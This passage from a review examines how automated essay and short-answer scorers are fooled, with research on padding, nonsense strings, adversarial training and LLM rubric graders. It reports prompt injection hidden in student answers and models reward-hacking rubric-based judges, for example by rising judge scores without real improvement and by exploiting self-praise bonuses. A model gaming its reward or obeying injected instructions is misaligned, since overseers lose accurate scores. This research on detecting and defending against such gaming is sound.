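They also left out each alteration in some versions, so there were 3 × 3 × 6 = 54 combinations, including the original answer. For each question and scorer, they looked for the combination with the largest average gain.

JZ was by far the easiest scorer to fool. On four of the ten questions, the best combination raised its average mark by more than one point. If the patent numbers the questions as the contest did, all four were marked from 0 to 2, so the gain was more than half the scale. Repeating the answer twice raised JZ's marks by an average of only 0.18 points, and LT's and XC's by less. Adding words from the question raised all three scorers' marks somewhat, and JZ's the most.

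An average gain can understate what a weak student would gain, because an answer that already has full marks can't go any higher. If a quarter of the answers started with full marks, an average gain of one point would mean that the others gained an average of 1.33 points. But a student might also gain less than the average, because the researchers could try every combination on a whole set of answers, while a student normally has one attempt and doesn't know which combination works best. A coaching company with access to the scorer could run the same tests and sell the results.

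JZ used the same design for every question, but it was much more vulnerable on some questions than on others. The difference probably came from what it had learned from each question's marked answers. Developers therefore can't predict a scorer's vulnerability from its design, and need to test the trained version for each question.

The patent suggests using the results to adjust the scorer. If long answers score too well, for example, the developer can flag any answer more than four standard deviations longer than average. That would catch many repeated answers, but adding 15 words from the question would rarely make an answer long enough to flag.

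### Why a random string got full marks

Unlike Higgins and Heilman, who started from real answers, many of which deserved some credit, Ding and colleagues generated answers that were meant to deserve none. Their 2020 study examined scorers typical of that time and used data from the same contest, with about 1,300 to 1,800 marked training answers for each of ten questions in science and English.

The researchers trained two scorers. One was a support vector machine, a standard program for sorting items into classes. It used the length of the answer, the 10,000 most common sequences of two to five characters, and the 10,000 most common sequences of one to five words. The other was a neural network, which learns its own representation of an answer from its words and characters. On real answers, agreement with human marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was .67 for the support vector machine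 and .77 for the neural network.

Ding and colleagues then produced 25,000 wrong answers using 25 methods. Some answers were random letters or words. Others consisted of fragments of students' answers, lists of nouns related to the question, or a correct answer with its words shuffled. The researchers also had GPT-2, an early language model, continue the opening words of real answers, which produced fluent but usually wrong text.

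On average, the support vector machine gave zero to about 77% of these answers, and the neural network to only 53%. The neural network was therefore much worse at rejecting nonsense, even though it agreed more closely with human markers. Two programs are too few to show a general pattern.

Up to 60% of the shuffled answers received at least partial credit. Some of this credit may be reasonable. If *bamboo* alone is a correct answer, a human marker might also accept "bamboo Pandas eat like to", although Ding and colleagues count it as wrong. Credit is harder to defend on the question about pandas, koalas and pythons, where shuffling the words removes the comparison the student had to make.

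On one chemistry question, the support vector machine accepted more than 90% of the answers made of random letters and gave full marks to *nswvtnvakgxpm*. The neural network accepted a similar share on a physics question.

The researchers traced the chemistry result to pairs of letters. In the random answers with the highest marks, the leading features were *ns*, *nv* and *kg*, which all occur in *nswvtnvakgxpm*. In real answers, *ns* and *nv* probably came from words such as *constant* and *investigation*, and *kg* is the abbreviation for kilogram. Students who used these words tended to get better marks, so the program learned to give credit for the letter pairs.

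A pattern like this is called a non-robust feature. It predicts the right result in ordinary data but has no connection with what makes the result right. As long as students write real words, *nv* is nearly as good a clue as *investigation*, but random typing often produces the pairs without the words. A string of 250 characters drawn at random from the 26 letters and the space has about a 64% chance of containing at least one of the three pairs. Other features must have helped too, since the program accepted over 90% of the strings.

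Letter sequences help a program recognise misspelt answers. *Bambboo* and *bamboo* share several, including *bam* and *amb*. When the researchers removed letter sequences and single words from the features, the support vector machine rejected nearly all nonsense answers of most kinds, but it agreed less well with human marks on real answers. Ding and colleagues warn that such a program would reject correct answers with many spelling errors, which could discriminate against some groups of students.

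Their other defences involved similar compromises. A filter based on the share of words missing from a dictionary caught most of the nonsense but also flagged 3.6% of real answers, which a teacher would then have to check. Adding information about grammatical structure increased the rejection rate by less than two percentage points. The best compromise was adversarial training, in which examples of the trick are added to the training set with the mark they deserve. With shuffled answers added, the support vector machine rejected most of the nonsense, though it still accepted some wrong answers. Its agreement with human marks on real answers fell less than under the other changes to the scorer.

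### Training a medical scorer to reject tricks

ACTA, a newer scorer, compares meanings as well as spellings, but it can still mark a related but wrong answer as correct. Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested it on medical examination questions in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*. In a typical question, a patient has tingling fingers and increasingly weak legs, and the test-taker must give the most likely diagnosis, which is Guillain–Barré syndrome.

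ACTA uses a language model to represent the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers. It finds the most similar answer in a set that people have already marked, and gives the new answer the same mark if the two are similar enough. The study used 36,735 real answers to 71 questions. On real answers it had not seen before, ACTA's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was .98 out of 1.

The researchers simulated three strategies for a student who isn't sure of the answer: copying words from the description of the patient, submitting a summary of it, or listing several diagnoses including the correct one. The examination's rules treat a mixture of correct and incorrect diagnoses as wrong. The table gives the share of these answers that the scorer wrongly accepted. "Combined" means that a statistical model, ridge regression, merged ACTA's results with those of four other language models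 trained on medical or scientific text.

| Strategy | ACTA, no defence | ACTA, trained on all three strategies | ACTA, trained on the other two only | Combined, trained on all three | Combined, trained on the other two only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the description | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Summary of the description | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Correct and incorrect diagnoses | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 3.5% | 6.8% |

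Copying words at random would earn about one undeserved mark in every 16 questions. Listing several diagnoses was far more successful, working 57% of the time in an earlier study by Baldwin and others that Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues cite. This is presumably because a list containing the correct diagnosis is more similar to a correct answer than to most wrong ones.

Whether a student benefits from listing several diagnoses depends on how much the student knows. A student who has narrowed the diagnosis to three equally likely possibilities has a 33% chance of being right by naming one, so naming all three would be better if ACTA accepted 43.5% of such lists. With two possibilities left, naming one gives a 50% chance and is the better choice. After adversarial training, ACTA accepted only 4.1% of lists, so naming one diagnosis would be better in both cases. The training therefore removes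 most of the incentive to list diagnoses, and ACTA's performance on real answers remained high.

Adversarial training also gave some protection against strategies left out of the training. Training on copied words and summaries reduced the success rate of lists from 43.5% to 6.7%. But after ACTA was trained on summaries and lists, copied words succeeded slightly more often than before. Combining models helped against copied words and summaries, but the combined scorer did no better than ACTA alone against lists when they were left out of the training.

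These rates apply to simulated answers, and real candidates may think of better tricks. The test set for the first experiment had only about 175 lists, so an acceptance rate of 4.1% represents about seven answers. The study covered a single subject, and Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues say they are unsure whether the results would apply to school tests or other kinds of writing. They also warn that a scorer trained to reject tricks could unfairly penalise unusual but honest answers, especially from non-native speakers.

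In a smaller test, the researchers had GPT-4, a large language model, mark the same kinds of answers. It wrongly accepted 1% of the lists but 11% of the answers made of copied words. Its explanations suggest that it accepted some of these because it worked out the diagnosis itself from the description of the patient, then gave the student credit for it.

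## Scoring by large language models

A scorer that represents the meaning of a text should be harder to fool than one that counts words. Large language models can detect that "koalas are specialists" and "koalas are generalists" make opposite claims, although the sentences differ by only one word. But a model that can detect padding may still give credit for it, depending on how developers turn the model into a scorer. They do this in three main ways.

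### Fine-tuned scorers, rubric graders and feature extractors

To build a fine-tuned scorer, developers take an existing language model and adjust its weights until its output matches human marks on a set of training essays. This is Page's method, except that the program finds the features itself, so anything that correlates with high marks, including length, can affect the score. Fine-tuned models also agree very closely with human markers. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, cite kappas of .78 to .80 for these models on a collection of American school essays, compared with .745 between human readers.

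A rubric grader is a language model that developers give a written scoring guide, or rubric, together with an essay to mark. It needs no marked essays, so it can't learn from human marks that long essays do well, but it may still have preferences from its original training.

A language model used as a feature extractor answers narrow questions about a response, such as whether the writer suggests a way to settle a disagreement, and a regression combines the answers into a mark. People therefore decide what can affect the score. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) describes a similar approach in the Duolingo English Test, an online language test. Each feature that comes from a language model can affect the total only through one part of the writing construct. The test's developers say that scoring directly with a neural network "cedes both control and verifiability".

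Huang and colleagues tested whether language models treat the criteria in a rubric separately when scoring. They took good responses from BESTEP, a Taiwanese English test for university students, and had a separate language model worsen them in one respect at a time, such as grammar. They recorded how the internal activity of 25 small models differed between the good and worsened versions, then pushed that activity towards "better grammar" while a model was scoring. If the model treated the criteria separately, this push should have raised the scores of responses with damaged grammar much more than a push towards "better vocabulary" did, but the advantage was only about 2% of the effect.

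Human markers also let an overall impression affect their separate marks, as Page's teachers probably did. Still, the result suggests that including argument in a rubric doesn't guarantee that the quality of the argument separately affects the score. The models had at most about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and had not been trained to follow instructions, so the larger models in commercial use may behave differently.

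### Repeating the answer

Repeating whole paragraphs was one of the most effective ways to fool e-rater in 2001, and it still worked on a fine-tuned scorer in 2025. In *Investigating adversarial robustness in LLM-based AES*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) found that duplicating the text raised the model's scores by an average of 0.93 points on a 1-to-6 scale.

In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) got the opposite result with a feature extractor. Their scorer marks a situational judgment test, in which test-takers read about a difficult situation and say how people should handle it. In one question, two friends leading a group project fall out over a strict schedule. The test measures skills such as collaboration and gives no marks for good writing. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 real answers in several ways and rescored them on the test's 1-to-5 scale.

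| Change to the answers | Average length in words | Average score | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 | |
| Repeating the whole answer | 107 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Adding a sentence that names the skill tested | 62 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Adding a restatement of the situation | 96 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Adding a stock phrase | 66 | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Moving the answer to another question on the same skill | 54 | 2.38 | −0.62 |
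| Moving the answer to a question on a different skill | 54 | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Duplication therefore raised scores by about 19% of the scale's range in one study and lowered them by about 7% in the other. Walsh and Ivan attribute the difference to large language models and classify the earlier scorer as not LLM-based. But Ravindran and Choi themselves call it LLM-based in their title, so the label explains little of the difference.

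A fine-tuned scorer learns from marks for whole essays, so it can learn to reward length if the long essays in its training set got high marks. By contrast, a feature extractor that checks whether an answer proposes a compromise gives the same result no matter how many times the answer proposes it.

The two tests also measure different things. Human readers tend to give longer essays higher marks, partly for good reasons, whereas raters of a 54-word answer about teamwork look for particular behaviour. Finally, Walsh and Ivan used models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, which are much more capable than the language models that developers usually fine-tune for scoring. Because the design, what the test measures and the model all changed, the comparison can't show which of them made the difference. Researchers could find out by building all three kinds of scorer from one language model, for one set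 of essays, and duplicating the same texts.

### What a memorised answer could still gain

Walsh and Ivan tested a stock phrase that promised to approach the situation in a respectful and non-judgmental way. It raised scores by only 0.17 of a point on average, but weak answers probably gained more, because the standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.17 to 1.02. Adding a restatement of the situation hardly changed the standard deviation. If the gain from the phrase shrank steadily as the original score rose, an answer that started at 1.5 would have gained about 0.4 of a point. Walsh and Ivan tried only one phrase, and say that combinations need more study.

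Answers to one collaboration question still averaged 2.38 when they were scored as answers to a different collaboration question. Only 13% of the answers moved to another question on the same skill got the lowest possible score. These were answers of all qualities, so a polished one would presumably do better. A weak candidate might therefore gain by memorising one good answer for each skill, if they can tell which skill a question tests. Walsh and Ivan recommend a separate flag for off-topic responses.

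Their scorer ignored most features of the writing itself. Random changes to 30% of the characters, which made the text barely legible, lowered the average score by only 0.13. When a language model rewrote the answers at different levels of complexity, the simplest version averaged 2.89 and the most complex 3.22, a modest gain for a difference of ten American school grades in reading level.

Both authors work for Acuity Insights, which provides the test. They reported weaknesses as well as strengths, but they chose which alterations to try, and nobody outside the company has repeated the work on this scorer.

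Both studies applied fixed changes to existing answers, so neither tested people who adapt over time. Real candidates can see their scores, compare notes and try something else, as the users of Pearson's templates did. Walsh and Ivan's test is also mainly for low-stakes feedback, so its users have had little reason to look for tricks.

### Length and style under a rubric

When language models score essays with a rubric, their scores correlate less with length than human scores do, at least on American school essays. Rangel and Davalos gave 1,000 essays and the official rubric to 18 openly available language models. Human scores had a rank correlation of .73 with essay length, while the median for the models was .42. All 18 models tended to score short essays higher and long essays lower than the human readers did.

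A weak relation with length could make a rubric grader harder to game by padding, but it also lowers agreement with human marks. The best of the 18 models had a kappa of .60, below the usual threshold of .70. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached .75, but on a sample of only 50 essays. Rangel and Davalos then used 100 essays with human marks to convert various measures to the human scale. Length alone gave a kappa of .69, higher than that of any of the 18 models. Combining length with the average mark from the three best models gave .76, about as high as the agreement between human readers.

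For one set of 100 essays, the formula was

score = −6.91 + 0.57 × average model mark + 1.39 × ln(number of words),

where ln is the natural logarithm. In Rangel and Davalos's example, all three models gave a 610-word essay a 3. The formula gives 3.68, which falls in the band for a 4, and the human mark was 5. Length has moved the result in the right direction.

If the writer had pasted the essay in twice, doubling the number of words would have added 1.39 × ln 2 = 0.96, whatever the essay's original length. The result would have risen to 4.64, which is in the band for a 5. The average mark from the three models would have had to drop by 1.7 points to cancel the gain. The correction that makes a rubric grader agree with human readers therefore restores the reward for padding.

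Rubric graders can also reward a formal style when their instructions forbid it. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They made three altered versions of each answer, one with grammatical errors, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 marked all the answers out of 10, with instructions to judge only the content and not to penalise style.

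Style made little difference to scores in mathematics and programming. In essays, informal language lowered scores by an average of 1.90 points with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen, and non-native phrasing lowered them by 1.35 and 0.90. Jadhav and colleagues tested only 20 essays. Rewriting an argument in slang may also weaken it, and they did not have people mark the altered versions to check. If the penalty is real, candidates could gain marks for content by polishing their language, which a chatbot can do for them outside a supervised test.

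Some rubric graders come closer to human marks than the 18 models did. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tested rubric grading on trial examinations taken by Estonian students in grades 9 and 12. The machine performed about as well as human raters on a rubric of nine criteria, including argumentation, use of sources and punctuation. The researchers still want trained assessors to remain responsible for the final marks, and they interpret the European Union's AI Act as making it unacceptable to grade an important examination without meaningful human control. An assessor who checks the machine's marks could also catch some of the essays that fool it.

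### Answers without content

Large language models that grade with a rubric reject most answers with no relevant content. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 on short answers to science questions, giving it the question, a model answer and the rubric. The researchers then replaced the students' answers with fixed texts. Some had no content, such as "I don't know", and others were written to influence the grader. Qwen classified more than 90% of these replacements as irrelevant, contradictory or outside the subject.

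This is a clear improvement on the neural network in Ding and colleagues' 2020 study, which gave zero to only 53% of the wrong answers, although the two studies used different questions and different kinds of nonsense. Some of the remaining failures came from the model's ability to fill gaps, so a scorer that only matched words could not have made them. When the answer was only the word "solution", the model sometimes reconstructed a correct explanation from the reference answer and gave the student credit for it. GPT-4 made a similar mistake with the medical questions.

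Deng and colleagues also found that the model was better at separating right from wrong than at awarding partial credit. Its accuracy was 76% with two categories and 57% with five, and it often marked irrelevant answers as partially correct. A student who writes something vaguely related to the question may therefore score higher than one who writes nothing relevant. Replacing words with synonyms, which had barely affected most e-rater scores, reduced the model's accuracy more than any other change to genuine answers. Some of the changed scores were justified because the new word had altered the answer's meaning.

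The researchers tried to catch uncertain marks by running the grader ten times on each answer and passing the answer to a person when the runs disagreed. With two categories, the strictest version raised accuracy from 77% to 81% and left about 14% of the answers for people to mark. But this only helps when the grader is inconsistent, so it won't catch a trick that produces the same wrong mark in all ten runs.

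A language model receives the student's answer in the same text as its instructions, so instructions hidden in an answer can sway some graders. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Automatic Grading Systems*, conclude that current rubric-based graders remain highly vulnerable to this. The high rejection rate that Deng and colleagues found for one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for others. Older scorers didn't have this weakness because they counted features such as commas and didn't follow instructions in the text.

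### Outputs tuned to an automatic judge

The null answers in Deng and colleagues' study come from research on rating chatbots. Developers often have one language model judge the answers of others, because human judges are slow and expensive. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed that a program could achieve a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used comparison, by giving the same irrelevant output to every request, so its score did not reflect the quality of its answers.

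Zheng and colleagues set out to deceive the judge. Later studies examine a process closer to coaching, in which a language model learns from its scores. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a judge scores them against a rubric, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Over thousands of attempts, the model adapts to its scorer as a test-taker would.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science questions, using rubric scores from a judge model as the reward. A panel of three stronger language models independently marked the same answers, but their marks weren't used in training. With a weak judge, the training scores kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the rubric points that the model newly gained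 early in training, and 65% by the end. A judge that agreed with the panel on 92% of decisions made gaming much less rewarding but didn't end it, as the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Both judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, left the required point unstated, or mentioned something merely related. These weaknesses are familiar in short-answer scoring, and they persisted in programs that represent meaning.

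Even accurate judging didn't guarantee better answers, because the rubrics were incomplete. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to faults it should avoid. In medicine, the panel preferred the answers of the model trained with the better judge on 86% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. Construct underrepresentation led to gaming here, much as it does when an essay scorer leaves out argument. The panel also consisted of language models, so it may share some of the judges' blind spots.

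The features most at risk of exploitation seem to be those that accompany good work. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases by adding a bonus for a chosen feature. On one set of tasks, the model began to exploit a bonus for certain words after 116 training steps, but took 478 steps to exploit a bonus for praising its own answer. Early in training, the favoured words had been slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, while self-praise had been less common. A feature that accompanies success becomes more frequent as the model improves, so the model soon encounters the bonus. Proxy features in essay scoring are chosen because they accompany good writing, so they seem to be at the same risk.

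Wang and colleagues also found that training with a biased judge could make the model perform worse. On a medical benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with an unbiased judge and 36.1 after training with a judge that rewarded self-praise. But in two of their eight experiments, the model never exploited the judge's bias, probably because it rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance.

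Revising a text to suit an automated scorer can have more modest effects. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had a language model review 984 scientific papers and edit them in response, for up to ten rounds. In the scenario where this worked, the overall score rose for 36% of the papers and stayed the same or fell for the rest. The same model reviewed and edited the papers, which should have made it easier to raise the scores. However, a scientific paper is much longer than an examination essay, so a few edits may change little of it.

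Developers have started to build defences into training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each step, so the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in the rubric before training begins. Neither method has an exact equivalent in a written test, where candidates need to know what the examiners expect.

The method *Rubric Dropout* uses to detect gaming would be easier to adopt. It compares a weaker judge's scores with a better judge's during training. If the gap between them widens, the model is probably exploiting the weaker judge. A judge that is always half a point too generous wouldn't widen the gap, because it raises every score by the same amount. A testing company could make the same comparison by having experienced readers mark a random sample of essays from every session and checking whether the machine's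 average score rises faster than theirs.

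## Whether vulnerability to gaming makes the scores invalid

Comparing a machine's scores with those of experienced readers over several sessions can reveal that test-takers are exploiting the machine. It doesn't settle how much exploitation would make the scores invalid. Some critics treat a nonsense essay with a top mark as proof of invalidity, but that conclusion needs more premises. Written out in full, the argument is:

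1. The program gives marks for proxy features.
2. People can produce these features without the skill.
3. Test-takers can find out which features earn marks, and can produce them cheaply.
4. Enough test-takers will do so, and some far more than others.
5. The scores therefore no longer support the interpretation that the testing company gives them.

A BABEL essay that e-rater scored 6 supports the first two claims for that one program. The next two claims are about candidates, so they need evidence of what candidates know and do.

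### Marks for proxies

Most defenders of automated scoring accept that the programs use proxies, but many deny that this matters. The introduction to *Automated Essay Scoring*, a 2003 book edited by Shermis and Burstein, compares a scorer to a light pen that measures the distance to a wall. The pen works nothing like a tape measure, but it gives the same answer, probably with less error.

The comparison between an essay scorer and a light pen used to measure a wall fails once test-takers adapt. Knowing how the pen works doesn't move the wall, so the pen stays accurate, but test-takers who know how the scorer works can change the surface features it measures.

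Page made a related argument in the same book. Testing companies decide which human readers to invite back by checking how well their marks correlate with other readers' marks. Page said that by that standard the computer should be invited back too. But a high correlation is better evidence about a person than about a program. Someone who marks ordinary essays well will almost certainly notice an essay that consists of one paragraph copied four times, so nobody needs to check. A program that marks ordinary essays well may not notice. In the short-answer study by Ding and colleagues, the scorer that agreed more closely with human markers also accepted more nonsense.

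Some features, such as grammar, mechanics and usage, are part of the skill itself. *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring*, an article from the American testing consultancy Center for Assessment, says that machines score these at least as well as humans do. But Madnani and Cahill (2018) write in *Automated Scoring* that length isn't relevant to writing proficiency and shouldn't be a feature in a scorer, however well it correlates with the marks. Both worked at ETS, whose e-rater has no feature called length. However, Perelman cites a 2008 ETS study by Attali and Powers in which organisation and development correlated so strongly with word count that it could replace both. The criticism that e-rater rewards proxies is therefore fair for organisation and development, its most heavily weighted features, but much less so for its error counts.

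### "It takes a good writer"

Shermis and Burstein have answered critics by arguing that it takes a good writer to write a bad essay that scores well. If so, a high score still identifies a good writer, even when the essay is nonsense. Page similarly argued that PEG used 30 to 40 variables, too many to coach anyone on at once, and that a person who mastered them all would probably be a good writer anyway.

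Some of the evidence fits the view that people who can game essay scoring are capable writers. Education Week (1995) interviewed Nicolas Wright, a student who got a high score for a grammatically correct but absurd essay opposing an outdoor recreation club because children might meet tsunamis, rabid aardvarks or sharks in the pools. Wright had since started at Colby College and was clearly not a weak writer. Many of the people who fooled e-rater in the 2001 experiment were experts on writing or language.

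However, a candidate can raise the score without mastering every variable. In Page's 1967 regression, length and the spread of word lengths had the largest weights, .32 and .30. If a candidate raised each by one standard deviation and changed nothing else, the predicted mark would rise by .62 of a standard deviation. Increasing length takes no skill, since a candidate can do it by copying a paragraph.

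Memorisation is an even bigger problem for the good-writer argument. A coach may need to write well to compose a template, but thousands of candidates can then memorise it and type it out, as users of the Pearson test did. Their marks then partly reflect the coach's English and their own memory. The argument is strongest for tricks that each candidate has to improvise, such as Wright's essay, but these are the least likely to spread.

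### Secrecy about the features

Another defence is that candidates can't aim at features they don't know about. Shermis and Burstein admit in their introduction that explanations of why automated scoring works are partly subject to "trade secrets". Keeping the formula secret makes tricks harder to find, but candidates can also learn from the scores.

*The Engine Driving Automated Essay Scoring* (2017), from Measurement Incorporated, the testing company that bought PEG in 2003, reports that Utah used the program to score its state writing test in grades 5 and 8, and that the practice website Utah Compose also uses it. The test and the website may use different models, but a pupil who revises an essay on the website can see how each change affects a PEG score without knowing the formula.

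Measurement Incorporated reports a study in which two thirds of the students whom PEG first identified as struggling writers left that category after five or more revisions with feedback. The company presents this as evidence that the program can help students as well as assess them, and it may be right. But the students' scores would also rise if they had only learned what PEG gives high scores to. To tell the difference, researchers could ask the students to write a new essay without feedback and have people mark it.

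Secrecy can also make gaming more unequal. NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by the American National Council of Teachers of English, objects that gaming sorts students by whether they know the tricks instead of by how well they write. Suppose a trick adds half a point and a share *p* of candidates use it, regardless of skill. The variance it adds to the scores is

0.5² × *p* × (1 − *p*).

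If the company publishes its formula and 90% of candidates use the trick, the added variance is 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0225. If the company keeps the formula secret but 20% of candidates buy the trick from a coach, the added variance is 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04, so secrecy distorts the ranking more than publication does. Secrecy distorts it less only if it keeps the share of candidates using the trick below 10%. If the 20% come mostly from families who can pay for coaching, the errors also favour richer candidates.

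Madnani and Cahill point out that test-takers want to know why they got their scores and how to improve. Keeping the scoring formula secret denies honest candidates this information. They also quote the joint American testing standards, which call for test developers to document the theoretical and empirical basis of a scoring algorithm. A company can do this without publishing every weight, but claiming trade secrecy doesn't replace the evidence.

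### The good-faith assumption

Even an easy and well-known trick does little harm if hardly anyone uses it. Page acknowledged that the research on PEG's scoring of essays by prospective teachers covered only "good-faith" efforts by motivated students who wanted good scores. For other essays, Page suggested subroutines that would flag odd ones for a person to read, such as one that looked for common vulgarities. The researchers in the *Education Week* article were confident that few students in a real test would risk failing by writing a crank essay.

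This reasoning confuses two kinds of good faith, wanting a high score and honestly attempting the task. Page was worried about playful or hostile students who wanted to embarrass the testing programme rather than score well. A candidate who memorises a template wants a high score but does not honestly attempt the task. Such candidates memorise because they fear failing, so high stakes encourage this kind of gaming even though they discourage pranks.

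A post on the website of the National Education Policy Center, an American research centre, responds to the charge that students write in bad faith by calling automated scoring "bad faith assessment". It objects that students must make a sincere attempt to communicate even though the software doesn't assess argument or meaning. This is a reasonable complaint about how testing companies treat students, but it isn't evidence that many students game the scores.

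Evidence on how many test-takers game automated scoring is patchy. The half-point gap between e-rater and human readers on GRE essays from mainland China suggests that memorised text was common in that group, while the gaps for other groups were small. Pearson has not published the share of candidates who memorise text for its English test. ETS's BABEL detector flagged very few real essays, but it would probably miss anyone who used the same tricks in moderation. There is therefore good evidence that gaming is widespread in some heavily coached groups, but for most other test-takers this is a guess.

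Page also thought in 2003 that the issue did not matter for most uses, because high-stakes tests required at least one human reading as well. Pearson's English test later relied on a program alone to mark essays, and PEG scored 344,000 responses to Utah's state test between 2009 and 2014.

### Human readers and length

Even if many candidates game the program, its defenders can reply that human readers have the same weaknesses. Perelman's own figures support this reply, because they show that length is associated with 40–60% of the variation in the marks human readers give to 25-minute essays.

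Perelman blames the tests. In his account, readers' marks were very inconsistent before the Second World War, when American students had an hour and a choice of questions. Testing organisations later made readers agree by setting a single question, giving readers a scoring guide and severely limiting writing time. He argues that under these conditions, much of the agreement comes from essay length. He cites a 2005 review by Powers, which found that length matters less when people write about something they know. NCTE adds that machines match human readers partly because testing companies train readers to mark like machines, for example by telling them not to judge whether information is accurate.

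Human marks are a questionable standard in other ways. In his foreword to the 2003 book, the psychologist Carl Bereiter describes 1980s research in which Sarah Friedman mixed essays by professional writers with students' essays. The readers didn't give the professionals particularly high marks. Bereiter took this as a sign that automated scoring could improve on human readers, perhaps by learning to distinguish professionals' essays from students'.

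Human readers have a mixed record with coached essays. Readers at Brooklyn College noticed when a batch of essays used the same connecting words in the same order, and Bejar and colleagues found no evidence that stock wording had affected human marks on the GRE. But when Pearson's raters were asked whether essays contained gaming, they disagreed on almost a quarter of them. Schools also teach to tests that people mark. In a 2003 book, Miles Myers, a former head of NCTE, cites the education researcher George Hillocks's finding that state writing tests had often locked schools into formulaic writing. Scores often went up when the scoring rewarded the formula.

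These findings show that replacing the machine with people doesn't remove the problem. But they don't make the machine's scores valid, because a program that learns an unjustified preference for length from human readers will repeat it. To choose between human and machine scoring, a testing company needs to know how much the same trick raises scores under each. The available comparisons mostly favour people. Repeated paragraphs fooled e-rater more than human readers, and human readers gave the GRE essays from mainland China lower marks than e-rater did. Higgins and Heilman's method, which scores real answers before and after a fixed change, could provide a fairer comparison if researchers had human readers score both versions too.

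Some of the evidence that machines match people is also weaker than it looks. Shermis and Hamner's 2012 study compared human readers with each other, but compared the machines with a final "resolved" score. According to Perelman's 2024 critique, the resolved score for four of the eight sets of essays was the higher of two readers' marks. Suppose an essay deserves 3.4. Two readers are likely to give it 3 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 3, or 4 and 4, so the resolved score is 4 in three of the four cases. A program that learns from resolved scores can learn to round up, while the readers have no reason to. On those four sets, the average resolved score was 0.12 to 0.18 above the readers' average. The comparison therefore favoured the machines. It also used essays from ordinary state tests, so it couldn't show how well either machines or readers would cope with gaming.

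### What the defences change

No defence refutes the whole argument, but each of the main ones weakens part of it.

| Defence | Effect on the argument | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flags for unusual essays | Crude tricks, such as copied paragraphs, stop earning marks | Some honest essays need a human reader |
| Human checks | Gamed essays lose some or all of their advantage in the final score | Slower and more expensive scoring |
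| Measuring more of the skill | The program depends less on proxies, and imitating skill takes more work | More development and computing, and possibly scores that are harder to explain |
| Tests of gaming | None directly, but they show how much each trick gains | Repeating them for every question and new version of the scorer |

Human checks can protect the final score even if the machine's mark is easy to inflate. How well they work depends on the rule for combining the marks, as the GRE's use of check scores showed. But schools still have an incentive to teach padding if the machine's mark counts toward the final score.

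Measuring more of the skill addresses the cause, but judging scorers by ordinary measures of accuracy can discourage it. Madnani and Cahill describe researchers who remove a feature because it takes a lot of computing and adds almost nothing to agreement with human marks. If the feature measured an important part of writing, the scorer no longer measures that part, though its agreement has barely changed. The loss could be serious once people start gaming the scorer. A measure of argument may add little among honest writers because the length and vocabulary of their essays already predict how well they argue. It would add much more in a group where some people had faked the length and vocabulary.

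Developers could make tests of gaming a required part of validation. Under the standards that Madnani and Cahill quote, those responsible for scoring should already document and correct "any systematic source of scoring errors". The quoted standards don't mention gaming, but a trick that reliably adds half a point is such a source. The standards also call for evidence of validity in relevant subgroups, which could reveal gaming concentrated in one of them.

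Testing scorers for vulnerability to gaming would take a lot of work. The Center for Assessment says that the most accurate scorers are trained on a specific question and a specific sample of test-takers, which makes every question "its own research project". Higgins and Heilman found that the same scorer can be easy to fool on one question and hard to fool on another, so each question would also need its own gaming test. Publishing the results could teach people the tricks, though a company could report how much the best trick raised scores without explaining it.

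Researchers can only test the tricks they think of. Cahill and colleagues accept that developers "almost certainly will not think of everything" and say they rely partly on the writing community to find weaknesses. That requires companies to let critics try their programs, which Pearson refused to do for Perelman in 2012.

### An invalid scorer or an invalid use

In most theories, validity is a property of how scores are interpreted and used, so the same scorer can be acceptable for one purpose and unacceptable for another. For example, Madnani and Cahill say that scores from a system designed to measure students' writing should not be used to judge their teacher, even if the system measures writing well. Similarly, Klobucar, Deane and colleagues say in *Automated Essay Scoring and the Search for Valid Writing Assessment* that when an assessment is meant to improve teaching, the relevant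 evidence is how changes in the curriculum relate to outcomes such as course grades.

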